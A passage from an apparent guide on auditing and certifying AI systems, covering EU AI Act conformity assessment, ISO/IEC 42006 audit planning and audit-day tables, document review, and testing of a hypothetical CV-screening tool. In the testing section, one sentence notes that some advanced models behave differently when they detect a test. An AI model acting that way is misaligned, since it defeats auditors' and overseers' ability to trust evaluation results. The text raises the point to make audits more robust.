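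The provider has to show that the system meets Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logs, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 43 determines who checks this. According to the text on the legal website Springlex, the provider assesses itself for everything in Annex III except biometrics, following the internal control procedure in Annex VI.

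Under Annex VI, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 of the Act. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, then checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale are consistent with that documentation. If satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. Nobody outside the firm needs to have seen the documentation, although buyers may take the CE marking on a CV tool for official approval.

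Providers of biometric systems may choose between Annex VI and an assessment by a notified body under Annex VII only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where the Commission has issued them, "common specifications". The European standards organisations write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission then lists them in the Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act main document and annexes*, authorities must presume that a high-risk system built to such a standard meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers. If no suitable standard exists, or the provider has applied only part of it, a notified body must assess the biometric system. The provider may choose any notified body, unless the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions, in which case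 a market surveillance authority carries out the assessment.

AI in a regulated product follows the procedure in that product's law, with the AI requirements added. Some of these laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. It adds that a manufacturer need not choose a third-party assessment merely because the product contains AI.

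### What a notified body examines under Annex VII

The European Commission's *Annex VII* combines the two kinds of certification. The notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and the documentation of each AI system, then keeps the quality system under surveillance.

Under point 3, the provider applies for approval of its quality system. It lists the AI systems covered, supplies the technical documentation for each, describes how it keeps the quality system effective, and declares that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient assessor. The notified body checks the quality system against Article 17, which includes requirements on design control, testing, data management and incident reporting, and gives a reasoned decision. The provider must tell the notified body about intended changes to the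 quality system.

Point 4 concerns the AI system. The provider applies separately and submits the technical documentation, which the notified body examines. Where relevant, and as far as its task requires, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate. For example, if a company sells cameras that identify people in a crowd, the assessor could count the dark-skinned faces in the training data instead of relying on the company's summary.

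The notified body can also ask for more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests of its own, as appropriate. A notified body that is satisfied with the provider's figures could therefore approve the cameras without running them.

Access to the trained model, including its parameters, is harder to get. The notified body must make a reasoned request, and can do so only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of verifying conformity and found them insufficient. Trade-secret and intellectual-property law still applies. An IT auditor would find this order strange, because auditors of conventional software can usually ask to see the program early on. An assessor usually learns more from testing a large model with well-chosen inputs than from examining its parameters, so the restriction is less of a handicap than it looks.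 However, some technical tests require access to the internals, and an assessor who wants to run them must first show why other means would be insufficient.

If the system conforms, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which identifies the system and gives the conclusions and any conditions. If not, it refuses the certificate and gives detailed reasons. A provider whose training data did not meet the requirements has to retrain the system before applying again. The notified body also assesses later changes that could affect compliance.

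Under the surveillance rules in point 5 of Annex VII, the provider must let the notified body into the premises where the AI is designed, developed and tested. The notified body carries out periodic audits, during which it may test the certified systems again. The annex does not set the interval between audits or require unannounced visits.

For AI in regulated products, the 2026 amendment makes the points on the quality system, data, tests, model access and surveillance part of the assessment under the law that governs the product.

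### Dates, standards and notified bodies in December 2026

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, saying that the standards and the national authorities were late. The National Law Review lists employment among the uses with the 2027 date.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Once one unit has been lawfully sold, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. The CV firm could therefore start selling its tool in November 2027 and avoid the conformity assessment as long as it made no significant design changes. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. Much could depend on whether retraining a model counts as a significant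 design change.

By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the EU AI Act was finished, and the others were still in development. According to Tristan Marcelin's *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), a timeline updated that month, the Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. In July 2026 they published the finished standard, EN 18286, which covers quality management systems for providers of AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one part of a larger set that applies across sectors. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

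EN 18286 covers the provider's organisation, so following it supports a presumption that the provider meets Article 17, but does not show that an AI system meets Articles 9 to 15. The Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", and until the remaining standards arrive, each provider has to work out what is appropriate for CVs. If those standards and the common specifications are still missing in December 2027, providers of biometric systems will have to use a notified body. ISO/IEC 42001 cannot replace the missing standards, because it is not a harmonised standard under the Act and its certificate carries no presumption of conformity.

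How the standards are made is disputed. CEN and CENELEC are private associations, yet their technical committees will in practice decide much of what the Act requires. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency in the process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

It is unclear how many notified bodies the member states have designated under the AI Act. Article 35 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of them, which providers can check. Notified bodies appear to be in short supply. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* describes member states that had fallen behind in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies for AI in medical devices.

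The July amendment lets notified bodies that already assess regulated products assess the AI in them too, provided that an authority has checked their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, and a single application can cover designation under both the Act and the product law where the product law allows it. The amendment also introduced a list of codes that define what each notified body is competent to assess. One set covers regulated products, another covers biometric systems, and a third covers technologies such as machine learning on text or generative AI. There is no code for hiring, education or credit.

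### A catalogue for assessing the AI system itself

Until the product-level standards are ready, a firm that wants its AI system assessed needs criteria from elsewhere. The Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS), a German research institute, published an AI assessment catalogue in 2021 and an English edition in 2023. It covers six dimensions of trustworthiness: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

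The assessment starts with a profile of the AI system, including what it does, where its boundaries are and who uses it. For each dimension, the developer then estimates how much harm a failure could do. The assessment can largely skip dimensions where a failure could do very little harm. The CV tool would need close examination for fairness and data protection but could hardly injure anyone physically.

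For each relevant dimension, the developer analyses the risks and sets targets, which should be measurable where possible. For fairness, the CV firm might commit itself to a ratio of at least 0.8 between the tool's recommendation rates for women and men. It then documents the steps it has taken to reach the target, covering the data, the model, the surrounding software and operation. An assessor judges whether the evidence is good enough and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Finally, the assessor looks at conflicts between dimensions. For example, detailed logs make the tool's decisions easier to trace but store more personal data about applicants.

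This comes much closer than ISO/IEC 42001 to the question an applicant would ask. The developer still chooses most of the metrics and targets and has to justify them, so two CV tools could pass with different definitions of fairness. A buyer would therefore need to read the targets as well as the verdict.

Fraunhofer wrote the catalogue for developers and assessors, who can use it now. However, it is a guideline rather than a certification scheme with its own accredited certifiers, and it is unclear how many companies have had a system assessed against it. Malta's scheme does certify particular systems, but the assessment need not cover fairness.

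### The choices for the CV tool

| Route | Open to the CV firm? | What it would leave unexamined |
|---|---|---|
| Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, voluntary | Whether the scores are accurate or fair, and anything outside the chosen scope |
| Following EN 18286 | Yes, voluntary | Whether the tool meets Articles 9 to 15 |
| Assessment against the Fraunhofer catalogue | Yes, voluntary | Later versions, and most of the firm's wider management of AI |
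| Self-assessment under Annex VI | Compulsory from 2 December 2027, unless the tool is exempt as an existing system | Nothing in principle, but no independent person examines anything |
| Notified body under Annex VII | No | Not applicable |

The firm cannot use Annex VII. Article 43 gives notified bodies no role in assessing hiring tools, and the new codes do not allow for a notified body that specialises in them. The firm could pay a notified body for a private assessment, but the result would have no special status under the Act.

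Other laws may also apply. For example, New York City requires an independent bias audit if an employer uses the tool to fill jobs there. The CV firm also uses the tool for its own hiring, so it will have duties as a user under the AI Act, such as assigning competent people to oversee the tool. The provider's conformity assessment does not establish whether recruiters at the firm or its customers read the applications that the tool marks "not recommended".

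With a limited budget, the firm would probably do best to build its quality system on EN 18286, since the Act will require a quality system anyway, and spend the rest on an independent assessment of the tool. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate makes sense if customers ask for it, or if the firm sells a range of AI products and changes them often. The European Union has made legal compliance somewhat cheaper for small and medium-sized companies. They will be able to supply the technical documentation on a simplified form, and those without partner or linked companies may also comply with some parts of the quality system in a simplified way. Whether the firm qualifies depends on its total staff and finances, not just on the 40 people who work on AI.

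### Should most providers assess themselves?

The original Act limits third-party assessment at first. According to its recitals, this is mainly because professional certifiers had experience with product safety, whereas hiring and credit systems pose different kinds of risk. Requiring every provider of a hiring, education or credit system to use a notified body would also create a long queue, and small companies would find it hardest to wait. Until there are standards on accuracy and data, certifiers would also have little to certify against.

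A provider that assesses itself still answers to the authorities. It signs the declaration, must show its documentation to an authority on request, and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized company.

Approval by a notified body does not guarantee that a product is safe. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, approved its quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that, under the medical-device law of the time, notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine the devices, although they had to act on evidence of a problem. The case is a stronger argument against relying on quality-system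 certificates than against outside assessment, since a laboratory test of an implant could have exposed the fraud.

The strongest reason to distrust self-assessment of hiring tools is that their mistakes are hard to see. People complain when a lift gets stuck, but an applicant whom a tool ranks too low gets the same rejection letter as every other rejected applicant, and the employer never meets the person it should have interviewed. Authorities that wait for complaints will therefore hear of few such cases. A firm that decides for itself what accuracy is "appropriate" also has an interest in the answer, even if its engineers are honest.

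The argument from short supply is also partly circular. Notified bodies have no reason to hire experts on recruitment software if the law gives them none to assess, and the shortage becomes a reason to leave the law as it is. The Commission can break this circle under Article 43(6), which lets it extend Annex VII to the other uses in Annex III, taking into account how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

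Self-assessment is defensible for now because an outside assessor would have to invent most of the criteria. This reason will no longer apply once the remaining standards are in force, and the case for outside assessment will then be stronger for hiring tools than for products whose failures are obvious. To judge how well self-assessment has worked, the Commission will need an independent party to test a sample of the tools that passed it.

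## Planning the audit and reviewing the documents

Suppose the CV firm applies for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers both building the screening tool and using it to hire. At first, certification bodies had only ISO/IEC 17021-1 to guide such an audit, and its rules apply equally to quality or environmental management. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements specific to AI (ISO, 2025). India's accreditation board, NABCB, assesses certification bodies with a checklist that includes the clauses of both standards, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*.

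The checklist omits Annex A, which covers audit time. The full annex appears in *JIS Q 42006*, the Japanese Standards Association's (JSA) draft of a national version of the standard. Japan adopted the standard without technical changes in August 2026 (JSA, *JIS Q 42006:2026*, 2026), and DIN, the German standards institute, has published a draft of the European version (DIN, 2026).

### The application and the scope

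The firm states in its application which activities it wants certified, where it carries them out, who does the work, what it outsources and which laws apply. It must also name any consultant who helped set up its management system, so that the certification body can check for conflicts of interest. At this stage NSAI, Ireland's standards authority, considers how many employees take part in the AI life cycle, how complex the AI is, how sensitive its use is and how far the client depends on outside parties. The certification body then decides whether it is competent to do the audit, and must explain why if it declines.

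The firm could ask for a certificate that covers only its developers, because the "organisation" in ISO/IEC 42001 can be a single department, according to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. ISO/IEC 42006 restricts such a narrow scope a little. The certification body has to make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the client's risk assessment covers services and activities that cross the scope's boundary. The developers would therefore have to consider what recruiters do with the scores, even if the auditors never examined the recruiters' work.

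The statement of applicability defines the scope, and the certificate must give the version of the statement that the auditors used. An employer who obtains the statement can at least check that its version matches the one on the certificate.

The audit programme must also identify the firm's roles. The CV firm is an AI producer because it develops the tool, and an AI user because its own recruiters use it. A firm with several roles needs a longer audit.

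### The audit team

Every auditor needs education or training at university level, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. Auditors must also complete at least 24 hours of training that covers AI management system audits. They must have completed at least ten audit days or three full audits of management systems under supervision in the past five years.

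Each auditor must understand the basic concepts of AI and the client's line of business, but the team can divide up harder subjects, such as machine-learning methods. Together, the team must be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the relevant part of the management system. At the CV firm, that could mean starting from a batch of wrongly rejected nurses and finding the missing test that would have caught the fault.

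A team that lacks a skill can bring in a technical expert, who may advise but not act as an auditor. It is unclear whether the expert's hours count towards the required audit time. ISO/IEC 17021-1 excludes them, whereas ISO/IEC 42006 describes the times in its Annex A as covering the audit team and any technical experts on site. If a certification body counted two days of a machine-learning specialist's work towards the required time, its auditors would have two fewer days for the audit.

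The team leader must have taken part in every stage of at least three management-system audits, under an experienced auditor who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Until the end of 2027, participation in three information-security audits under ISO/IEC 27001 can count in place of the ISO/IEC 42001 experience. The exception is practical because few people had audited AI management systems when the standard came out. As a result, people trained in information-security audit may lead many of the first certifications.

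One year of AI work is a low requirement for an auditor who must judge a model. It is more reasonable for a management-system audit, which does not require that judgement. But an auditor with so little experience might not notice that the engineers had tested the tool on applications from its training data, which can inflate every accuracy figure in the file.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

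A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. During an audit, it may point out that something could be better, but it may not recommend a specific solution. The standard also explicitly bars it from carrying out a client's internal audits, even if the work is called an "inspection" or "assessment". It may teach public courses that use generic material, and it may make a preliminary visit solely to settle the scope and see whether the client is ready.

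If one of a certification body's auditors used to be a consultant to the client, the recognised remedy is to keep that person off the client's audits for two years. ISO/IEC 42006 also forbids the certification body to outsource any certification work. It can still use freelance auditors, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not treat a contract with an individual as outsourcing.

These rules mostly prevent auditors from checking their own advice, and the client still chooses and pays the certification body. The CV firm can collect quotations from several bodies and transfer to another if it finds its current one too strict. To limit this pressure, the certification body must show that its sources of income do not compromise its impartiality, and the person who decides on the certificate cannot be one of the auditors. However, that person also works for the certification body, which would lose the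 client if the firm transferred.

Raji and colleagues think policymakers have given too little attention to such arrangements. They compare AI audits with the certification of companies' environmental and social conduct, where the companies often select and pay their auditors and the standards are vague. They warn that certificates issued under these conditions can become "cheap talk" that approves whatever a company already does. From a survey of audit systems in other fields, they identify five things that a designer has to settle: how to pick the target and scope, how to keep auditors independent, what access and legal protection to give them, what qualifications and methods to require, and what must happen after the audit.

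ISO/IEC 42006 is most detailed on qualifications and methods. Its rules on independence do not limit the client's power to select and pay the auditor. The results stay largely private, since the audit report goes to the client and the certification body must keep it confidential. Raji and colleagues would consider that a serious gap, because they see publishing the results as one of the conditions for an effective audit.

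An independent auditor can also miss the main problem. Raji and colleagues give the example of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency that regularly tested facial recognition software but did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019. When it did, it found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

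The best-known experiment on who should pay auditors took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the environmental regulator required many factories to have their pollution audited. Each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the regulator to change this for a randomly selected group of factories. Each of these factories was randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements, and later in the experiment the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

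Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit, while repeat measurements often showed that the factories were above it. Auditors under the new arrangement reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

The experiment is good evidence that auditors distort their findings when the client chooses and pays them, and that a different arrangement can largely prevent this. It is weaker evidence about the effect of changing who pays, because the researchers introduced central payment together with random assignment and repeat measurements. An AI certification scheme that copied only the central payment might achieve much less.

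Auditing a management system also differs from Gujarat's smoke audits. A second technician can put a probe in the same chimney and get a comparable number, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether the CV firm's risk assessment is adequate. Gujarat's regulator could assign auditors because the audits were compulsory. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, so a firm that disliked its assigned auditor could choose not to be certified.

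The method would transfer best to claims that can be retested. If an auditor reports that the tool recommends women at 0.85 times the rate of men, a second team can run the same applications through the same version and compare the results. An accreditation body could repeat a random sample of such tests and fund this with a small levy on every certificate. The client would still choose the auditor, but being lenient would be riskier for the auditor.

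### Calculating the audit days

The price of an audit depends largely on the number of audit days, so both the client and a certification body competing for its business have a reason to keep that number low. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 therefore prescribes a starting number of days, based on the number of people involved in the AI life cycle and the organisation's role. An audit day is eight hours of one auditor's work.

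| People involved | AI producer | AI provider | AI user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 16–25 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| 46–65 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 13.0 |

The audit of an employer with 40 people who work with a bought CV tool would start at 6 days. The audit of the CV firm, which both produces and uses AI, starts at 11.5 days. Providers and users start at about two thirds of the producer's figure, and an organization with several roles starts about a third above it.

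Sensiba, a certification firm, publishes the table in English for organisations of up to 175 people. Its figures match those in Annex A, but some of its explanations differ from the annex. It labels one column "AI Developer or Provider", whereas the annex's heading mentions only providers, and ISO's AI vocabulary classes a developer as a kind of producer. A firm of 40 people that only develops AI might therefore expect 6 days when it needs 8.5. Sensiba also advises organisations to include third-party vendors in the headcount. The annex includes contract staff who work under the organisation's control, and part-timers in proportion to their hours, but excludes external service providers.

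The certification body must adjust the starting figure for the number of legal frameworks that apply, the number of AI systems, the number of those systems with high-risk or sensitive purposes, the number of third-party contracts, and any controls beyond the 38 in ISO/IEC 42001. Annex B, which is guidance, suggests how many days to add. Suppose the CV firm sells its tool in the EU and New York, has seven relevant contracts and has added two controls of its own.

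| Factor | At the CV firm | Days added |
|---|---|---|
| Legal frameworks | Two, of which the starting figure covers one | 1.0 |
| AI systems | One | 0 |
| High-risk or sensitive purposes | One, hiring | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Third-party contracts | Seven, of which the starting figure covers five | 0.2 |
| Extra controls | Two | 0.2 |
| Total | | 1.9 to 3.4 |

The audit would then take between 13.4 and 14.9 days, but the guidance is not quite consistent. In one of its examples, a five-person medical-device firm has a single high-risk system, and the calculation adds no time for it. By the same reasoning, the CV firm's audit would take only 12.9 days.

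At least 70% of the calculated time, which excludes travel, should normally go to the examination, in person or remotely, and the rest to planning and writing the report. According to JSA, this percentage comes from experience with information-security audits. For an audit of 13.4 days, 70% is about nine and a half days, or less than a week for two auditors.

Annex B offers an alternative method, in which the certification body scores the business and its AI systems and looks up a percentage in a table. The CV firm's business score would be 5, with 2 for working in a regulated sector and 3 for having extra controls. Its AI score would be 6, with 1 for having few systems, 3 for a high-risk purpose and 2 for moderate dependence on suppliers. For these scores, the table gives an increase of 10% to 50%, for a total of about 12.7 to 17.3 days.

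If the firm dropped its two extra controls and kept to the standard list, its business score would fall to 4 and the increase would disappear. Adding two controls of its own could therefore lengthen the firm's audit by almost six days, which is more time than auditors should need to examine them.

### Whether headcount is a fair measure

The use of headcount comes from older kinds of audit. Under the rules for information-security audits, auditors calculate audit time starting from the number of people who work under the organisation's control, as European Accreditation's *Question 35.3 ISO 27001 ISMS calculation of audit time* (2018) explains. ISO/IEC 42006 narrows this to people involved in the AI life cycle. An accreditation body can check the number against the payroll, and two certification bodies should get roughly the same number. More people also usually means more interviews, handovers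 and places where staff may not follow the procedure.

Headcount is a poor measure of how much harm a system could do. In one of the annex's examples, a company uses an AI system to track the working time and efficiency of all 10,500 of its employees. Only 427 people count as involved in the AI life cycle, and the audit takes 12 days. That is about as long as the audit of the 40-person CV firm, and shorter than most of the estimates for it.

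A firm can also reduce its headcount without reducing its risk. If 16 of the CV firm's 40 people label training data and the firm hands this work to an outside company, 24 people remain and the starting figure falls from 11.5 to 9.5 days. The extra contract adds back only a tenth of a day, yet the auditors have more to find out, because the outside company's staff now decide what counts as a good application. Replacing 16 programmers with AI coding agents would also lower the starting figure by two days.

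The adjustments allow for some of this. The certification body can consider further factors if it documents them, so it could add audit days because the tool scores a million applicants a year or because the firm retrains the model every month. It would then have to quote a higher price than a competitor that did not add those days.

Commercial pressure has affected such calculations before. European Accreditation's *Audit time calculation to ISO/IEC 20000-6* (2024) describes a certification body that audited IT service management, where the rules allow audit time to be reduced by up to 30%. Its calculation tool gave a reduction of exactly 30% in 95% of cases. The tool included so many grounds for reduction, totalling up to 70%, that the complexity of the business did not affect the result. ISO/IEC 42006 gives some protection because certification bodies should treat the adjusted total as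 a minimum. But the alternative method in Annex B also allows reductions of up to 30% for organisations with few systems, little regulation and few controls.

Headcount is a defensible starting point for planning an audit of an organisation. It would be a bad way to plan tests of the tool itself, because the number of test cases depends on the claim being tested.

### Stage 1

The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system, mainly from documents, and decide whether the firm is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they examine how the system works in practice. The certification body LRQA usually takes two days for stage 1, according to its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*. Its auditors talk to top management about the business, then review the scope, the AI policy, the risk assessment, the statement of applicability, the legal requirements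 and the records of internal audits and management reviews.

The auditors must write up the results and point out any concerns that could become nonconformities in stage 2. For example, they might find that the CV firm's impact assessment covers the employers who buy the tool but not the applicants. The firm then has time to correct this. If the problems are serious, the certification body can postpone or cancel stage 2.

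The findings can also change the plan. If the auditors discover a second AI system that the firm forgot to mention, they may need more days or a colleague with different skills. Before stage 2 goes ahead, the certification body has to review the stage 1 report and confirm that the stage 2 team is competent. ISO/IEC 42006 allows the leader of the stage 1 team to do this, but LRQA has someone independent carry out a technical review first.

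### What to request

To do a useful review, the auditors need both policies, which show what management wants, and records of what the staff did. For the CV tool, they could ask for the following.

| Document or record | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Risk and impact assessments | Whether each serious risk leads to a control, and whether applicants appear at all |
| System description | The current model version, the other components and their suppliers |
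| Data records | The years and employers the applications came from, who labelled them, and what the firm left out |
| Test plans and raw results | Whether the firm set the pass mark before it ran the test |
| Release approvals | Who approved each version, and which results that person had seen |
| Release log | Which model file ran on which dates |
| Complaints and incidents | Whether known faults led to changes |

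A firm that has prepared the technical documentation for the EU AI Act should already have most of this. The auditors should ask for the raw test results as well as the summary. They should also ask for complete logs and choose their own sample from them, because a firm that picks the examples will naturally pick good ones.

### Tracing one claim

The CV firm advertises that its tool agrees with experienced recruiters nine times out of ten. To check this from the documents, the auditor must first find out what the claim means. Suppose the firm explains that it gave 2,000 applications to both the tool and a panel of recruiters, and that the two agreed on 1,800.

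The auditor asks for the raw results, one row per application, and counts 2,400 rows. An engineer had excluded 400 two-column CVs because the software could not read them properly. Real applicants also send two-column CVs, so the claim holds only for CVs that the tool can read. If the tool had reached the wrong verdict on all 400, the agreement rate would have been 1,800 out of 2,400, or 75%.

Next the auditor looks at where the applications came from. The data records should show who the recruiters were, whether they could see the tool's score before they decided, and whether any of the applications were also in the training data. To check for this overlap, the auditor can ask an engineer to search for near-duplicates and watch the search. Comparing file names would not be enough, since people send almost the same CV to several employers.

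The test record should identify the model, preferably by the hash of its file. In this case the hash belongs to version 3.1, but according to the release log, customers have been using version 3.4 since June. The firm's claim was therefore about a model that its customers no longer use. The product manager signed an approval for version 3.4, but it mentions only faster processing and has no accuracy results attached.

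This shows that the firm has no evidence for what it tells customers and that somebody could release a retrained model without testing it, though version 3.4 may be no less accurate. The missing test matters more to the management-system audit than the advertisement does, because the firm could release a much worse model the same way next time.

The auditor should also work in the opposite direction, picking a few releases from the log and looking for their tests and approvals. This may reveal versions that nobody tested, whereas starting from the advertisement leads only to the tests that the firm chose to cite. Financial auditors also work in both directions. They go from the accounts back to the delivery notes to find invented sales, and from the delivery notes to the accounts to find sales that the company left out.

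A team has only about two days for stage 1, so it can follow very few claims in this much detail. It should choose those that customers or applicants rely on most and leave the others for stage 2.

### When the file describes the intended system

Firms write down how they mean to work, then get busy and work differently. This, rather than forgery, is probably the most common weakness of document review. The CV firm may have a careful procedure for monthly accuracy checks that nobody has followed since the engineer who wrote it left.

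A document that describes the intended system rather than the one in use often lacks version numbers or dates, gives duties to job titles that no longer exist, and repeats phrases from the standard. Other signs are that every test in the file passes at the first attempt and that all the documents date from the month before the audit. None of this proves much on its own, since many firms sensibly tidy up before an audit. Templates and language models have made it easy to produce a complete and well-written set of policies, so a polished file is weaker evidence of good management than it used to be.

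A better check is to compare the descriptions with records of everyday work that people have little reason to embellish, such as access logs, error tickets, messages about failed releases and invoices for rented computing power. If the system description says the last training run was in March, but the August invoice shows a week of heavy use on machines suited to training, the auditor should ask what the firm was training. If the procedure requires monthly accuracy checks, the auditor should ask for the results from a particular month, such as last February, rather than an example.

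The auditor can also ask the firm to produce a list from the live system during the meeting, showing the current model file, its hash, the cut-off score and the people with permission to change them. This takes a few minutes, and the team can investigate any difference from the written description in stage 2.

Sometimes a file describes an intended system for a legitimate reason. AIQI Consortium thinks a new organisation may be able to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before it is fully operational, provided it can show evidence of suitable procedures and governance. This is workable for a management system, but a customer could easily misunderstand the certificate. The auditors would have judged mainly the design of the controls, much as in a Type 1 report on a conventional system, and seen little of how the controls work under pressure. LRQA, at least, expects the client to have completed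 one internal audit and one management review by stage 2.

### When the client withholds source code or data

Before the audit, the certification body has to ask the client whether any material is too confidential or sensitive to show the auditors. ISO/IEC 42006 gives source code, raw data and records about the design and effectiveness of controls as examples. The certification body then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without the material. If it cannot, it must tell the client that the audit will not take place until the two have agreed on suitable access.

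The auditors therefore have no right to see the source code. They can only refuse to audit, and how hard they should push for material depends on what they need it for. If the CV firm withholds its training code, the auditors can probably still check how it manages changes by using the approvals and the release log. Without the firm's test results, however, they cannot tell whether it follows its own rule about testing before release, and they should not go ahead with the audit.

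Raw applications are harder to obtain because they contain personal data that the firm may have good legal reasons to protect. There is usually a compromise. The auditors could look at a sample on the firm's computer without taking copies, or an engineer could replace names and addresses with codes. The auditors could also write a query, have an engineer run it and receive only the totals. In that case, they should watch the engineer run it and check a few rows against the original records, because otherwise they are relying on the firm's summary again. The two sides must agree on such safeguards and write them into the certification agreement.

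An IT auditor would recognise most of these arrangements from work with payroll or medical records, but with a learned system, much more depends on the data. An auditor who sees neither the applications and their labels nor any tests of the model knows very little about the product the firm is selling.

The rule also works only if the certification body is willing to lose business. It earns nothing from an audit it refuses to start, and the client can go to a competitor that is easier to satisfy. Customers may not find out what the client withheld, because the certificate does not have to list it. The auditors should record in their report what they could not see, why, and what they examined instead, and an employer considering the tool should ask the firm for that part of the report.

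## Testing the system's predictions

The document review found no evidence that version 3.4 of the CV tool agrees with experienced recruiters nine times out of ten, because the firm tested version 3.1. To measure the agreement rate for version 3.4, someone has to run it on real applications and compare its verdicts with recruiters' decisions. Two applications were enough to test the hand-written licence filter, but testing the learned model takes hundreds or thousands, and the result depends heavily on how the auditor chooses them.

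### Designing the test

"Nine times out of ten" could mean several things, so the auditor first turns it into a statement that a test could disprove. For example, the statement might be that version 3.4 gives the same verdict as the majority of a three-recruiter panel on at least 90% of the applications that customers received between July and September. Before seeing any results, the auditor writes down this statement, how many applications to test, and how to handle files that the tool can't read. In the firm's own test, an engineer excluded 400 two-column CVs. The plan should settle such decisions in advance because they are easy to justify afterwards.

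Auditors can skew results too. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, mention the risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or the model that gives the most favorable results. A plan dated before testing begins makes this harder to hide.

The applications must be new to the model, so the safest source is applications that arrived after the firm finished training version 3.4. The auditor should draw them at random from customers' systems instead of accepting a folder from the firm, and remove near-duplicates of the training data. The recruiters on the panel must not see the tool's scores. The auditor should also measure how often the recruiters agree. If any two of them agree on only 85% of applications, many of the tool's "errors" are probably borderline cases.

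Before the run, the auditor checks that the model file has the same hash as the file customers use. The auditor then submits the applications through the ordinary upload page, so that the test includes the text extraction and the cut-off. An ordinary customer account is better than a special test account because the firm could configure a test account differently, and because some advanced models behave differently when they detect a test. The auditor's report should give counts as well as percentages, the margin of error, the applications left out, and every comparison the auditor made, including those that showed no difference.

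The plan must also specify who bears the burden of proof. If the tool matches the panel on 910 of 1,000 applications, the true rate could plausibly be from 89% to 93%, so the auditor can't be confident that it reaches 90%. If the tool matches on 890, the range is 87% to 91%, and the auditor can't be confident that it falls short. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test and compare its starting assumption to a legal presumption. An auditor who presumes the claim true until the data disprove it would let it stand at 890 matches, while one who presumes it false until the data support it would reject it even at 910. For an advertising claim, presuming it false seems fairer, because the firm chose to make the claim and can pay for a larger sample.

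### Rerunning the developer's tests or writing new ones

An auditor can check the firm's figures with little effort by rerunning the developer's test. The auditor could pick 100 random rows from the results for version 3.1, submit those applications to version 3.1 again and see whether the scores match. If they don't, either the records are unreliable or the firm has kept the wrong model file. The auditor can then run the full test on version 3.4 to see whether the updates made the tool better or worse on the same applications.

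The auditor needs a new test if the old one left out relevant cases, as the firm's did, or measured something other than the claim. The auditor also needs one if the engineers have used the old test many times to choose between versions. Each time they keep the version that scores best, they fit the tool a little more closely to those 2,000 applications, even if none of them was in the training data. An auditor with enough time should run both tests. If the tool scores 94% on the firm's test and 86% on the auditor's, the firm's test is probably too easy.

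Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, match the Act's requirements to specific checks, which they divide into controls and tests. For robustness and accuracy, the tests include extreme inputs, adversarial attacks, deliberately introduced faults and changes in the data. However, they word several of these as questions about what the developer has done, such as whether anyone has done adversarial testing. An assessor could answer that by reading a report. Relying on the report saves time if the developer tests well, but an assessor who doubts the developer's tests has to run new ones.

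### How many cases

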